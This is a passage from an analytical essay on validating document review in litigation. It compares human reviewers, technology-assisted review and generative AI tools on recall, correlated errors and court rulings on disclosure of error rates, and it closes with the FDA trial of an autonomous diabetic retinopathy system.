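The 2026 guidance from Ahmadia and colleagues addresses some of these problems. It recommends that legal teams define what counts as complete before the review starts, and that teams using several methods validate them with a single sample across the whole collection, which would catch keyword losses that separate tests might miss. It also states that completion is not a fixed recall target. This is reasonable because recall depends so much on who grades it, but it leaves each team to decide how much is enough.

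### Concealed or never measured

The charge that parity hid weak absolute performance is partly right. Researchers disclosed weak human performance. Both founding studies published the reviewers' scores, and advocates of TAR used those scores to promote it. But in most real cases, nobody had measured recall, so there was no score to disclose. The estimate that Verizon's original review had found only about 23% of the responsive documents comes from a sample that researchers re-read for a study about two years later. Courts did little to change this. Ahmadia and colleagues write that federal courts have not said often enough, or in general enough terms, what successful e-discovery is.

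The standard made it easier to overlook the difference between good and mediocre software. As a rule of thumb, Grossman and Cormack suggest that 70% recall and 70% precision over the whole process, measured blind, are consistent with an adequate review. Of the five topics from 2009, the human assessors reached both figures on only one. H5 and Waterloo reached both on three and fell short by less than three points on the other two. These scores came from a grader whom the teams had consulted, so they may be generous. The two teams could have defended their work without comparing it to human review.

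The other teams had more to gain from the comparison with human reviewers. They averaged about 38% recall on the same topics, missing well over half of the responsive documents, but they could have pointed to professional reviewers who found 25% and 37% of them. A court that asked only whether software was no worse than people might have accepted their results, even though their recall was low enough to be a reason to worry.

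The likely reason so few lawyers checked is that a producing party had little to gain from a number that might embarrass it, especially if it could defend its software by citing published studies of other people's reviews. Cost doesn't explain it. Reading a validation sample of 2,400 documents at 25 an hour takes 96 hours. At the Verizon review's price of $8.50 a document, that would cost about $20,000, compared with $13.6 million for the review itself. An independent senior lawyer would charge more, but the total would still be small for a case of that size.

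Lawyers could have tested the no-worse-than-human claim directly in their own cases. Grossman and Cormack describe a method in which two equally qualified teams independently read the same validation sample. One team's decisions serve as the reference standard, and the other team is the human baseline. If the review under test scores at least as well as the second team, that is some evidence that it was as good as manual review of those documents. In 2020, about a decade after lawyers began relying on the comparison, Grossman and Cormack wrote that nobody had yet used this method.

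## Equal error rates with different errors

If software tied with a second human team on the same validation sample, it would satisfy the second premise of the no-worse-than-human argument, but this would not establish the fourth premise, that equal scores mean equal consequences. Recall counts every responsive document equally. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) imagine a case with 1,000 responsive documents, made up of 800 technical reports and 200 emails. The software finds 700 of the reports but only 50 of the emails. The table adds a human team with the same overall recall.

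| | Responsive | Found by software | Found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | 800 | 700 (87.5%) | 600 (75%) |
| Emails | 200 | 50 (25%) | 150 (75%) |
| All documents | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 750 (75%) |

If the case depends on what managers told each other by email, the requesting party is much worse off with the software. A single error rate also does not show whether errors cluster, whether a party can influence them, or whether anyone can explain them afterwards.

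### One fact in five documents

Suppose an important fact appears in five documents, each read by a different person, and each reader misses 30% of responsive documents. If their errors are independent, the chance that they miss all five is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243, or about 0.24%

Now suppose a classifier also misses 30% of responsive documents, but because it fails on certain kinds of document. If the five documents are all of one kind, the classifier will find all of them or none. It will miss all five at most 30% of the time, because it can't miss all five more often than it misses any one of them.

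Both reviews have 70% recall, so each misses 1.5 of the five documents on average. The classifier finds all five much more often (70% of the time, against 17% for the readers), but a party that needs the fact only once gains little from this.

Real reviewers work from the same instructions, so their errors aren't independent. Suppose the instructions mislead them about one fact in ten, so that they miss 90% of the documents containing those facts and about 23% of the others. Their recall is still 70%, but they now miss all five documents about 6% of the time.

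| Pattern of errors | Recall | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent readers | 70% | 0.24% |
| Readers with partly misleading instructions | 70% | 6% |
| Classifier that fails on one kind of document | 70% | Up to 30% |

The middle row is invented, but shared misreadings do happen. They accounted for nearly a third of the missed documents that Grossman and Cormack sorted in 2011. The classifier's errors may also cluster less than the last row assumes. If the fact appears in an email, a spreadsheet and meeting minutes, software that misses one may catch another because the wording is different. The real difference between people and software is therefore probably smaller than the difference between 0.24% and 30%, and its size depends on the collection.

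### How often a review loses a fact altogether

Roitblat, the founding study's lead author, has since defended imperfect recall on similar grounds. *FOMO* (Roitblat, 2021) argues that the parties want the information in the documents rather than the documents themselves, so the requesting party loses little if a missed document repeats what the produced ones contain.

He models a review that has found 100,000 responsive documents and missed 25,000, a recall of 80%. A topic that appears in about one in 33,000 responsive documents has a 5% chance of being absent from the documents found and a 53% chance of appearing in at least one of those missed. Multiplying the two gives a 2.6% chance that the topic appears only among the missed documents. The same method gives 3.6% at 70% recall and 4.3% at 60%.

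Roitblat treats 2.6% as roughly the highest risk a party should fear, but the risk is higher for rarer facts. If a fact appears in only one responsive document, a review with 80% recall has a 20% chance of missing it. With two documents and independent errors, the chance is 4%. A decisive email may well exist in a single copy, and a lawsuit can involve many rare facts. Roitblat also assumes that the review misses documents at random, but accepts that a biased search could neglect some topics.

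He tested the idea on 1,676 short messages expressing prejudice, which software had sorted into 100 topics. A classifier found 81% of the messages and missed 318, but the ones it found covered all 100 topics. He then simulated continuous active learning and reported that the method's non-random order did not affect the distribution of topics. This is some evidence against severe clustering. But even the rarest topic had about four messages, so a random search with the same recall would almost never have missed that topic. The topics were groups of associated words, which are much broader than a fact such as who knew about a defect and when.

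*Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports similar results. In their simulations, continuous active learning reached high recall both on a whole topic and on each of its facets. Guha and colleagues cite this work but want tests on more collections and algorithms before they rule the problem out.

Their doubts come partly from medical imaging, where researchers call the problem hidden stratification. Some software for classifying chest X-rays often failed on images with no visible chest drain, apparently because it had learned to detect the drain along with signs of disease. Something similar could happen in discovery if a party trained one model on two requests, one with 100,000 responsive documents and the other with 21. The model could miss all 21, and its recall would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

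Finding a document doesn't guarantee that anyone will use what it contains. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, notes that reviewers may have seen a document without recognising its importance. That document would still count as a success in the recall figure.

### Who can steer the errors

The producing party usually chooses the software, the training examples, the stopping point and the measure it reports. Guha and colleagues examined how a party could weaken a search through these choices, carelessly or on purpose. In a small simulation, they gave an active-learning system one responsive email and hid another responsive document among 1,329 non-responsive ones. The system confidently misclassified the hidden document until about the 400th round of training, so a team that stopped earlier would have missed it. The researchers caution that their model was very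 simple and that other systems might behave differently.

The choice of measure can be just as important. In a dispute over validation in *Epic v. Apple*, an antitrust case, Epic complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. Epic argued that if these counted, Apple could report recall above 75% while finding only 57% of the other responsive documents. The dispute arose even though the parties had already agreed to leave large sets of duplicated or automatically generated documents out of the recall calculation.

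Guha and colleagues say there is too little data to tell how often producing parties exploit such choices, and they conclude that abuse is possible but preventable. Courts can already punish deliberate sabotage, and it is hard to carry out because the other side may learn of the missing information from a witness. Guha and colleagues worry more about tactics that probably break no rule, such as stopping early or reporting only overall recall. They expect errors mostly to favour the producing party, which weakens its incentive to get the search right.

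People can steer a manual process too. In a lawsuit over the Sandy Hook school shooting, the victims' families complained that the gun-maker Remington had handed over more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 images of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socialising. A lawyer who wants a narrow search can also write narrow instructions for 200 contract reviewers. Those instructions would probably be harder to keep secret than a change to a software setting, because 200 people would have read them, but the software may keep a better record of what happened. Guha and colleagues suggest that courts may find it easier to write rules for systematic tools than for ad hoc human judgment.

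Steering also limits what a published comparison can prove. A fair test might show that software and people make similar errors under neutral settings, but a party with a stake in the result may choose different settings.

### Language models that fail together

Law firms that use different generative AI products for review might still miss the same kinds of document. Nobody seems to have measured this in discovery, but researchers have studied correlated errors among language models on other tasks.

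The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, which suggests that switching to a better model from another vendor may not make errors much more independent.

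In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm rank applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. This resembles the five-document example, with firms in place of readers. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, though, so shared errors may not explain all of the difference.

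Some wrong answers are tempting to everybody, so agreement on wrong answers doesn't show that models are more alike than people. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a 2026 study, offers a way to allow for this. Among the cases where at least one of two models answers a question wrong, it calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer, then compares that share with a baseline that reflects how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question.

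In document review, a decision is usually yes or no, so two reviewers who are both wrong about a document have made the same error. Their error overlap is then the number of errors both make divided by the number at least one makes. Suppose two reviews each miss 30 of 100 responsive documents. If their misses are unrelated, they will have about nine in common and together miss about 51 different documents, an overlap of about 18%. A much higher figure would suggest shared blind spots.

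*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The study cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. This comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. The difference may also partly reflect the choice of questions, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

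The evidence closest to law comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which gave models a multiple-choice test. When models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The study attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but weaker models among the 15 may also have lowered it.

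Pooling judgments works better when they are more independent. Grossman and Cormack (2021) estimate in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that the majority vote of three independent experts might reach about 75% recall and precision, compared with 65% for one expert. A legal team that used three language models could not assume the same gain, or treat a second model's agreement as strong evidence that the first had missed nothing.

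### When systematic errors are easier to fix

One advantage of clustered errors is that someone who finds a few may be able to correct the rest. If software misses emails full of abbreviations, the legal team can add examples or change the instructions and run it again on the whole collection. If tired reviewers have missed scattered documents, the team may have to read everything again. When human errors come from a misunderstanding, a supervisor can correct the instructions, but people must then re-read the affected documents.

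This argument depends on someone first finding the errors. In the earlier example, a review discarded 950,000 documents, of which 3,800 were responsive. A random sample of 1,600 discarded documents would contain about six responsive ones. If half of the 3,800 were missed because of the same blind spot, about three of the six would be too, and a careful reader might notice what they had in common. But if the blind spot covered only the five documents containing one important fact, the sample would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

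The person checking the errors also needs a reason to look closely. Guha and colleagues recommend letting the requesting party inspect responsive documents that the software wrongly rejected, and they note that the Justice Department has adopted this practice. Software can also group the errors to help people spot patterns.

An error is also often easier to explain afterwards if software made it. An investigator who has the same version, settings and documents can rerun the software and test which changes alter the result. A reviewer who coded thousands of documents months ago is unlikely to remember why she rejected one of them. The advantage disappears if the producing party has not kept those records or the vendor has since replaced the model. Many generative tools also write a reason for each decision, which can help an investigator find a pattern, although a plausible reason may not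 be what produced the decision.

### What a parity test would have to report

To support the fourth premise, a comparison would need to report overall scores for the software and the reviewers, and break down both sets of results by document type, importance and relevant subgroups, such as request, employee or language. In content moderation, the subgroups would include groups of people. The overlap in misses would show whether the software missed the same documents as the reviewers or different ones.

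To compare the importance of what each review missed, independent graders could mark the key documents before learning which review had found them. They should also check whether the information in a missed key document appears in one that the same review found. This would test Roitblat's argument directly, because missing the tenth copy of a fact would count for much less than missing the only one.

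These breakdowns can require very large samples. Measuring 75% recall to within about 10 percentage points takes around 72 responsive documents of each type. If 1% of a collection is responsive and a tenth of those documents are of one type, a simple random sample would need about 72,000 documents. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that breaking recall down may be infeasible when responsive documents are rare. When evaluators find too few documents of a type, they should report the counts and the uncertainty instead of a precise-looking percentage.

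Testing many groups also makes it more likely that software as good as the reviewers will fail. Suppose the software equals the reviewers on each of ten document types, and each test is large enough to give it an 80% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. The parties would do better to choose a few groups that matter to the case, and a margin for each, before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise the producing party could choose groups that make the results look even, and the requesting party could keep dividing the documents until it found a group on which the software did badly.

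## How the standard moved the burden of proof

Before 2012, lawyers who relied on software to sort documents had no court decision to cite. Many lawyers doubted that judges would accept the practice, as Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) recall in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, and anyone who tried it had to be ready to explain why people had not read everything. In the summer of 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California instead placed the initial burden on the party objecting to the software, denying plaintiffs the error figures for a generative AI review because they had not identified a specific deficiency in the other side's production.

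### Acceptance with measurement attached

The 2012 decision in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* ended the uncertainty. The case was a sex discrimination suit with more than three million emails to search. The two sides had agreed in principle to use predictive coding but disagreed about how. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved the defendant's protocol partly because of the 2010 and 2011 studies. He also relied on the parties' agreement, the volume of email, the likely savings and the openness of the process. The defendant had offered to show the plaintiffs all the non-privileged documents it used to train the software, including non-responsive ones.

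Peck did not accept the defendant's proposal to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an expected cost of $200,000. He held that the cut-off would have to depend on what the statistics showed, because stopping at 40,000 might leave many important documents behind. He also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Rule 26(g) required a lawyer to certify a complete production. The rule's words "complete and correct" apply to the disclosures that parties make at the start of a case, and he doubted that any lawyer could honestly certify that a production from three million emails was complete.

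In March 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a dispute between two mining companies, that it was "now black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR if it wanted to. He added that it was "inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review", because parties would avoid TAR if they feared that extra scrutiny would lead them to spend more on court fights than they saved on review. But he listed ways for a requesting party to check the work, including an estimate of recall at the end, samples of the documents marked non-responsive, and a check for gaps in the production.

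That July, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, Peck appointed Maura Grossman, co-author of the 2011 study, as special master to help resolve the parties' disputes over TAR. He repeated that the standard was "reasonable and proportional under the circumstances", not perfection. He explained that he had allowed the parties to run keyword filters before TAR because he felt bound by their protocol, though he said such filtering "should not occur in a perfect world".

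The US Tax Court addressed the comparison with human review more directly in *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner* (2016). The Internal Revenue Service had accepted predictive coding and chosen a target recall of 95%, then complained that a keyword search turned up documents the software had missed. Judge Ronald Buch refused to order more production. He called it a myth that human review is the gold standard, and also a myth that a party's response must be perfect.

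Buch's first point removes a reason for distrusting software, and his second lowers the requirement for every method. Neither point implies that a party can do without a recall figure, and the IRS had one in *Dynamo*.

A month later, in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a plaintiff asked Peck to make the city use TAR instead of keyword searches. Peck said TAR was generally the better method but declined to force it on the city. He reasoned that the responding party is usually best placed to choose how to search its own files, and that it may choose a reasonable method even if a better one exists. He allowed that TAR might one day become so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but he did not think it was that common yet.

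### What an objector has to show

The equal-treatment argument for leaving TAR unmeasured is that judges should not ask more of TAR than of manual review. Since they have rarely asked lawyers who used manual review to measure their results, the argument goes, they should not ask lawyers who use TAR to do so.

The argument for equal treatment is weak because it relies on judges rarely having asked parties to measure manual review. That habit came from a trust in manual review that the 2010 and 2011 studies undermined. Equal treatment is therefore as much a reason to start measuring manual review as to stop measuring software.

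In most disputes, the objector must instead point to something wrong with the production. This is hard because the production contains only what the review found. Suppose a party reviews 200,000 documents and hands over 40,000, of which 36,000 are responsive. If 1% of the 160,000 discarded documents are responsive, the review missed 1,600 and its recall is 96%. If 15% are responsive, it missed 24,000 and its recall is 60%, but the requesting party receives the same 40,000 documents in both cases.

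A requesting party can sometimes get evidence elsewhere. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* suggests comparing a production with other sources, tracking custodians (the employees whose files are searched) who seem to be missing, and noting absent email threads. If a third party handed over 50 responsive emails it had exchanged with the producing party, and only 30 of them appeared in the production, recall for such emails would be about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 74%. The emails would not be a random sample, and some might be missing because their owner deleted them. Still, a judge would probably find such a gap more persuasive than a general complaint about software. In a case about internal conversations, though, there may be no outsider with copies.

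Proving that the software did worse than people would be even harder for an objector, since somebody would first have to pay for a human review of the same documents. A producing party can therefore rely on the general claim that software is no worse than people, with little risk that anyone will test it in that party's own case.

### The LinkedIn ruling

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* is an antitrust class action by people who paid for LinkedIn's Premium service. In May 2026, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would run 25 search strings over its files and then have Relativity aiR, the generative tool from the Redgrave studies, classify the matching documents. The searches matched 204,444 documents. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn explained that it had used no training set, that the tool was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples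 from each category of decision.

The plaintiffs did not object to the tool making final decisions. They asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the keyword filter, to make LinkedIn run the tool over all of 19 custodians' files, and to order disclosure of elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work. She refused all three requests in an order signed on June 30.

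She found that the plaintiffs had neither shown that any of the filter's 25 strings was too narrow nor raised concerns when LinkedIn first disclosed them. Two custodians' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running the tool on everything would be expensive. But she ordered the two sides to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs come back if they could not agree.

She gave two reasons for her decision on the error figures, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length. First, the parties' agreed order on electronic documents required a party only to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents, and LinkedIn had disclosed this and more. Second, the plaintiffs were seeking "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how the other side searched. Courts disfavour such requests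 unless the requesting party demonstrates a specific deficiency, and the only deficiency the plaintiffs had named was the size of the document population.

The ruling is easy to defend on that record, because the plaintiffs made a weak showing and asked for more than they had negotiated. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) dates the agreed order to 2023, when lawyers were not yet thinking about AI review, and notes that nobody tried to amend it. The ruling is also a magistrate judge's discovery order, so it does not bind other courts.

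The reasoning is more troubling as a general rule. LinkedIn was already sampling the tool's decisions, so it probably had most of what it needed to estimate elusion, and the plaintiffs had no other way to learn the figure. Toal and colleagues conclude that sampling and validation helped make LinkedIn's process defensible. But LinkedIn had only described its sampling and did not have to disclose the results, so the plaintiffs could not tell whether it had found no missed documents or hundreds.

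The approval of the keyword filter rests partly on the 2013 *Biomet* decision, which Grossman and Cormack criticised for overlooking what a filter had lost. The filter in *Schulte* might be much better, but the elusion figures the plaintiffs requested would probably not have shown whether it was, because they exclude the documents the filter removed.

In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), Peck, who has since left the bench, describes the ruling as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. That seems right about the acceptance of new technology, but the two decisions are further apart on disclosure. In the 2012 decision, Peck approved the defendant's process partly because it was open, and wanted to see statistics before setting a cut-off. LinkedIn had no training documents to show, but it had sampling results, and Peck had said in *Rio Tinto* that sampling the rejected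 documents was one way to check a review.

Beeler has ordered review statistics in other circumstances. During a dispute over a set of documents known as "Ajax" in *Updateme Inc. v. Axel Springer SE*, Beeler (2018) told the defendants to provide a chart of how many documents they had reviewed and what share were responsive. A responsiveness rate is less informative than an elusion estimate, but the order shows that judges can require figures about a review when they think them likely to help resolve a dispute.

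No later decision on error figures for a generative AI review appears to have displaced *Schulte*. A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026), published in November, still cites it for the keyword filter. A ruling reported in December reached the opposite result on prompts, the written instructions given to the AI. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a district judge's decision that the prompts an expert witness's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions and so had to be disclosed. Nobody had kept a complete record of them. The decision has little bearing on ordinary document review because experts have their own disclosure duties.

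### Disclosure by order, agreement and subpoena

Other requesting parties got more in 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that on July 2, two days after Beeler signed her order, another magistrate judge in the same district ruled on a TAR dispute between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Uber. On July 7, a third magistrate judge approved an agreed protocol in *James v. Cerebras*, which eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) covers. The FTC has also set its own terms in some investigations, according to Mondaq's *FTC Issues Rigorous Requirements On Using AI-Assisted Review Or Technology-Assisted Review*.

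| | Source of the terms | What the requesting party gets | Numerical requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn* | Contested ruling | Search strings, name of the tool, outline of the quality checks | None |
| *FTC v. Uber* | Contested ruling | Random sample of 300 non-responsive training documents | 75% recall (the FTC wanted 85%) |
| *James v. Cerebras* | Agreement | All prompts and later changes to them, the model and its version, validation details | Elusion of no more than 3% |
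| FTC investigations | Agency's instructions | Prompts, relevance scores and reasons, rates of agreement between AI and people | 75% recall and 75% precision |

The Uber ruling comes closest to a counterexample. The FTC had objected to the scope of Uber's document production, and Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the judge thought the training documents would give some insight into how Uber had trained its software. He cited two older decisions, *Rio Tinto* and *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), in which judges acknowledged that courts were split on how much a party must reveal about its use of technology-assisted review (TAR).

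The contrast between *Schulte* and *Cerebras* is weaker than Minerva26 suggests when it presents them as two judges' opposite instincts about whether generative AI review needs its own rules. In *Cerebras*, the judge approved terms the parties had negotiated, rather than imposing them over an objection.

The *Cerebras* terms also combine extensive disclosure with an undemanding test. In the earlier example of a million documents with 10,000 responsive ones, a review that found none of them would have an elusion of only 1%, well below the 3% limit. The protocol deals better with responsive documents lost before the review begins. According to Minerva26, a party that combines search terms with AI review must say so, compare the number of documents found with and without the extra filter, and let the other side sample what the filter excluded.

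The FTC's requirements, by contrast, could be hard to meet in some collections, as Mondaq warns. They are absolute, so a company cannot satisfy them by showing that people would have done no better. The human assessors of 2009 would have met them on only one of the five topics. The thresholds apply to companies that use TAR or AI, so a company that had people read every document would apparently be exempt, however badly they performed.

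### The dispute over Rule 26(g)

Lawyers argued about unequal requirements like these soon after *Da Silva Moore*. In a 2013 article in the *Federal Courts Law Review*, Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks argued that Rule 26(g) places particular obligations on lawyers who use TAR. They wrote that a lawyer who hands decisions to software should control its training and then use statistical sampling to check that the result is adequate.

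Grossman and Cormack replied in the same journal in 2014. They objected that Rule 26(g) applies to every method of review and contains no special duties for TAR. They also feared that courts might turn the article's recommendations into a fixed standard before anyone knew which practices worked best. For example, some of the recommendations suited software trained on random samples but fitted poorly with continuous active learning. They argued that a lawyer should be able to rely on all the available evidence, including earlier scientific tests of the method, the competence of the people applying it, and a proportionate sample at the end.

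Grossman and Cormack have the better reading of the rule, whose text does not distinguish between people and software. But Schieneman and Gricks make a good practical point. A supervisor can ask a reviewer why she rejected a document and correct her before she repeats the mistake. A lawyer using TAR may not discover a systematic mistake without sampling, so a reasonable inquiry may need to include more sampling when software makes the decisions. The extra sampling follows from applying the same rule to different circumstances and does not require a higher standard for software.

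The reference to earlier scientific tests should be read with caution because the 2011 study measured two unusually strong teams. Only the sample taken at the end of a review can show whether that review did as well as those teams.

ComplexDiscovery observes that when lawyers use generative AI for review and nobody reads most of the documents, a lawyer's reasonable inquiry consists largely of writing the prompts, sampling the results and keeping records of both. A lawyer who skipped the sampling would have little basis for certifying the review.

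### Validating none or validating all

There are two ways to treat people and software alike. Judges can require measured results from neither, or from both.

*Schulte* is close to the first. Beeler applied the ordinary presumption against discovery on discovery, which would also protect a party that used contract lawyers. This approach costs little and leaves the choice of method to the party that knows its own files, but a bad review by either method will usually go unnoticed.

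The protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case about alleged price-fixing by chicken producers, is the best-known example of the second. Grossman, again serving as special master, helped to design it. It requires a sample of about 3,000 documents whichever method a party uses:

| Sampled from | TAR followed by human review | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that reviewers marked responsive | 500 | 500 |
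| Documents that reviewers marked non-responsive | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents that the software excluded from human review | 2,000 | – |

A subject-matter expert then codes the mixed sample blind. The producing party gives the other side the results, an estimate of recall and any responsive, non-privileged documents that the review missed. The protocol treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure may be acceptable and a higher one may not be, depending on what the review missed.

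This arrangement removes the need for a human baseline, because each party has to account for the results of its own review. It also covers the combination of software and people that most parties use. At 25 documents an hour, reading the sample would take about 120 hours.

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), Grossman and Cormack argue that people should demand evidence that a review method works, whoever is promoting it. They compare the marketing of unproven methods to the sale of patent medicines. Practice guidance has moved somewhat in the same direction. Ahmadia and colleagues include validation steps for purely human review as well as for TAR and generative AI.

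Courts can audit human decisions too. In a 2025 ruling in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a judge let Uber examine samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items their lawyers had marked responsive, and negotiate over disputed items. HaystackID's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* notes that the judge acknowledged departing from the traditional practice of letting producing parties decide for themselves. A year later, Uber faced similar scrutiny when the FTC obtained its training documents.

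### The case for keeping the figures private

Producing parties object to sharing validation results for several reasons, starting with cost. The FTC's instructions ask for a recall estimate with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. At 75% recall, that takes about 800 responsive documents:

n = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 800

If 1% of the collection were responsive, a party would have to read a simple random sample of about 80,000 documents to find that many. Similar arguments arise in private lawsuits. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), which Sidley summarises, the parties disagreed about whether to test a search by recall or elusion and how precise the test should be. The plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of error of 2 points, and the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of 5. For a simple proportion, the plaintiffs' proposal requires a sample of about 3,400 documents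 and the defendants' about 385.

These figures justify avoiding very precise estimates in small cases, but they hardly justify skipping the *Broiler Chicken* sample in a large one, especially if software has already saved money. Robinson (2026) reports in *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document* that, in a 2026 survey of the e-discovery industry, 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both generative AI review and on-site attorney review put the AI in a lower price band. The group is small and may not be typical, but the result supports the view that some savings would be left for checking.

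Producing parties resist the idea that they should spend their savings from AI on anything extra. Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* argues that companies adopt AI to reduce the cost of discovery and that opponents wrongly treat its use as a reason to widen the search. The argument is stronger against a demand to review terabytes of additional files than against a request for a sample of documents already under review.

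Peck's deterrence argument also has some support. In January 2026, lawyers at Winston & Strawn wrote in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (LegalTech News) that many sophisticated clients would not let generative AI make the main decisions on responsiveness until courts had ruled on it. They were describing a fear that judges might reject the method, not a fear of disclosing error rates, though a client could easily have both. Deterrence is a serious problem when only software has to pass a validation test, because parties can avoid the test by going back to manual review or keywords. They would gain much less by switching if manual review faced the same test.

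The third objection concerns confidentiality. Courts generally protect the written instructions that lawyers give to human reviewers, because these can reveal how the lawyers see the case. Berman and colleagues advise clients to claim the same protection for prompts, while accepting that courts may disagree. Equal treatment favours the producing party here, because if it could keep a 20-page memo to contract reviewers private, it is hard to see why it should lose that protection by giving the memo to a language model. Producing non-responsive documents is also intrusive, since the other side is by definition not entitled to see them.

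This applies only weakly to an elusion or recall estimate, which reveals neither strategy nor the contents of any document. A requesting party might reasonably also want the sample sizes and counts behind the estimate to calculate the margin of error, but those would reveal little more. The most likely drawback is another dispute over whether the expert coded the sample correctly. The parties could limit it by agreeing in advance on a neutral person to resolve disputed documents.

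Requesting parties' underlying complaint is that they have to prove what only the other side can measure. Since *Schulte*, the usual advice, including from Minerva26, has been to negotiate for the figures at the start of the case. That helps a party with bargaining power and lawyers who know what to ask for. It does little for a plaintiff who has few documents of her own and so nothing to trade, or for one whose lawyers signed a protocol before anyone expected a language model to make the decisions.

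### How much the evidence contributed

The comparative studies were most influential at the beginning. Without them, Peck would have found it harder in 2012 to treat predictive coding as a serious alternative to reading documents or running keyword searches, and Buch would have had less support for calling the gold standard a myth. The studies gave judges a good reason to drop any presumption that a review was inadequate unless people read every document.

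The rest of the shift came more from existing discovery rules. In *Hyles*, Peck believed that the evidence favoured TAR over keywords, but let the city use keywords because the choice belonged to the responding party. By 2026, the comparison with people was no longer needed. Beeler's reasoning would have been the same if the 2011 study had found software slightly worse than people. ComplexDiscovery reports that her order cites none of Peck's three decisions. She relied instead on cases about keyword filters and discovery on discovery, and on the parties' own agreement.

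Those rules are why the producing party chooses the method and an objector ordinarily has to make the first showing. They don't settle whether a judge should order a simple measurement of the result, since the proportionality test weighs the likely benefit of information against its cost. The judges in *Broiler Chicken* and the 2025 Uber ruling worked under the same federal rules and approved checks on the review. If a party has already sampled its discarded documents, reporting the result costs little, and the studies of human reviewers suggest that the benefit could be large whether people or software did the work.

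## Carrying the standard over to medicine

Lawyers rarely find out which documents a review missed, but doctors often learn of a missed disease because it causes symptoms later or shows up at the next check. Medical researchers can therefore test the four premises of the no-worse-than-human argument more directly, although they don't always do so. An AI system for diabetic eye disease had to reach fixed accuracy targets, and one for mammography had to match radiologists on the number of cancers that were discovered later. For a system that renews prescriptions in Utah, the main evidence so far is how often doctors agree with it.

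### Fixed targets for an eye test

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if untreated. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a physician reading the images. It uses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic to determine whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the study behind that decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. An independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded each patient's eyes and found more than mild disease in 198 of them. The targets were for sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears).

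| Measure | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial didn't compare the software with doctors, so it didn't depend on premise 1, that existing practice is acceptable. It also handled premise 3 well, because the reading centre worked from wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and retinal scans taken by certified photographers, so its grades didn't depend on the software's output.

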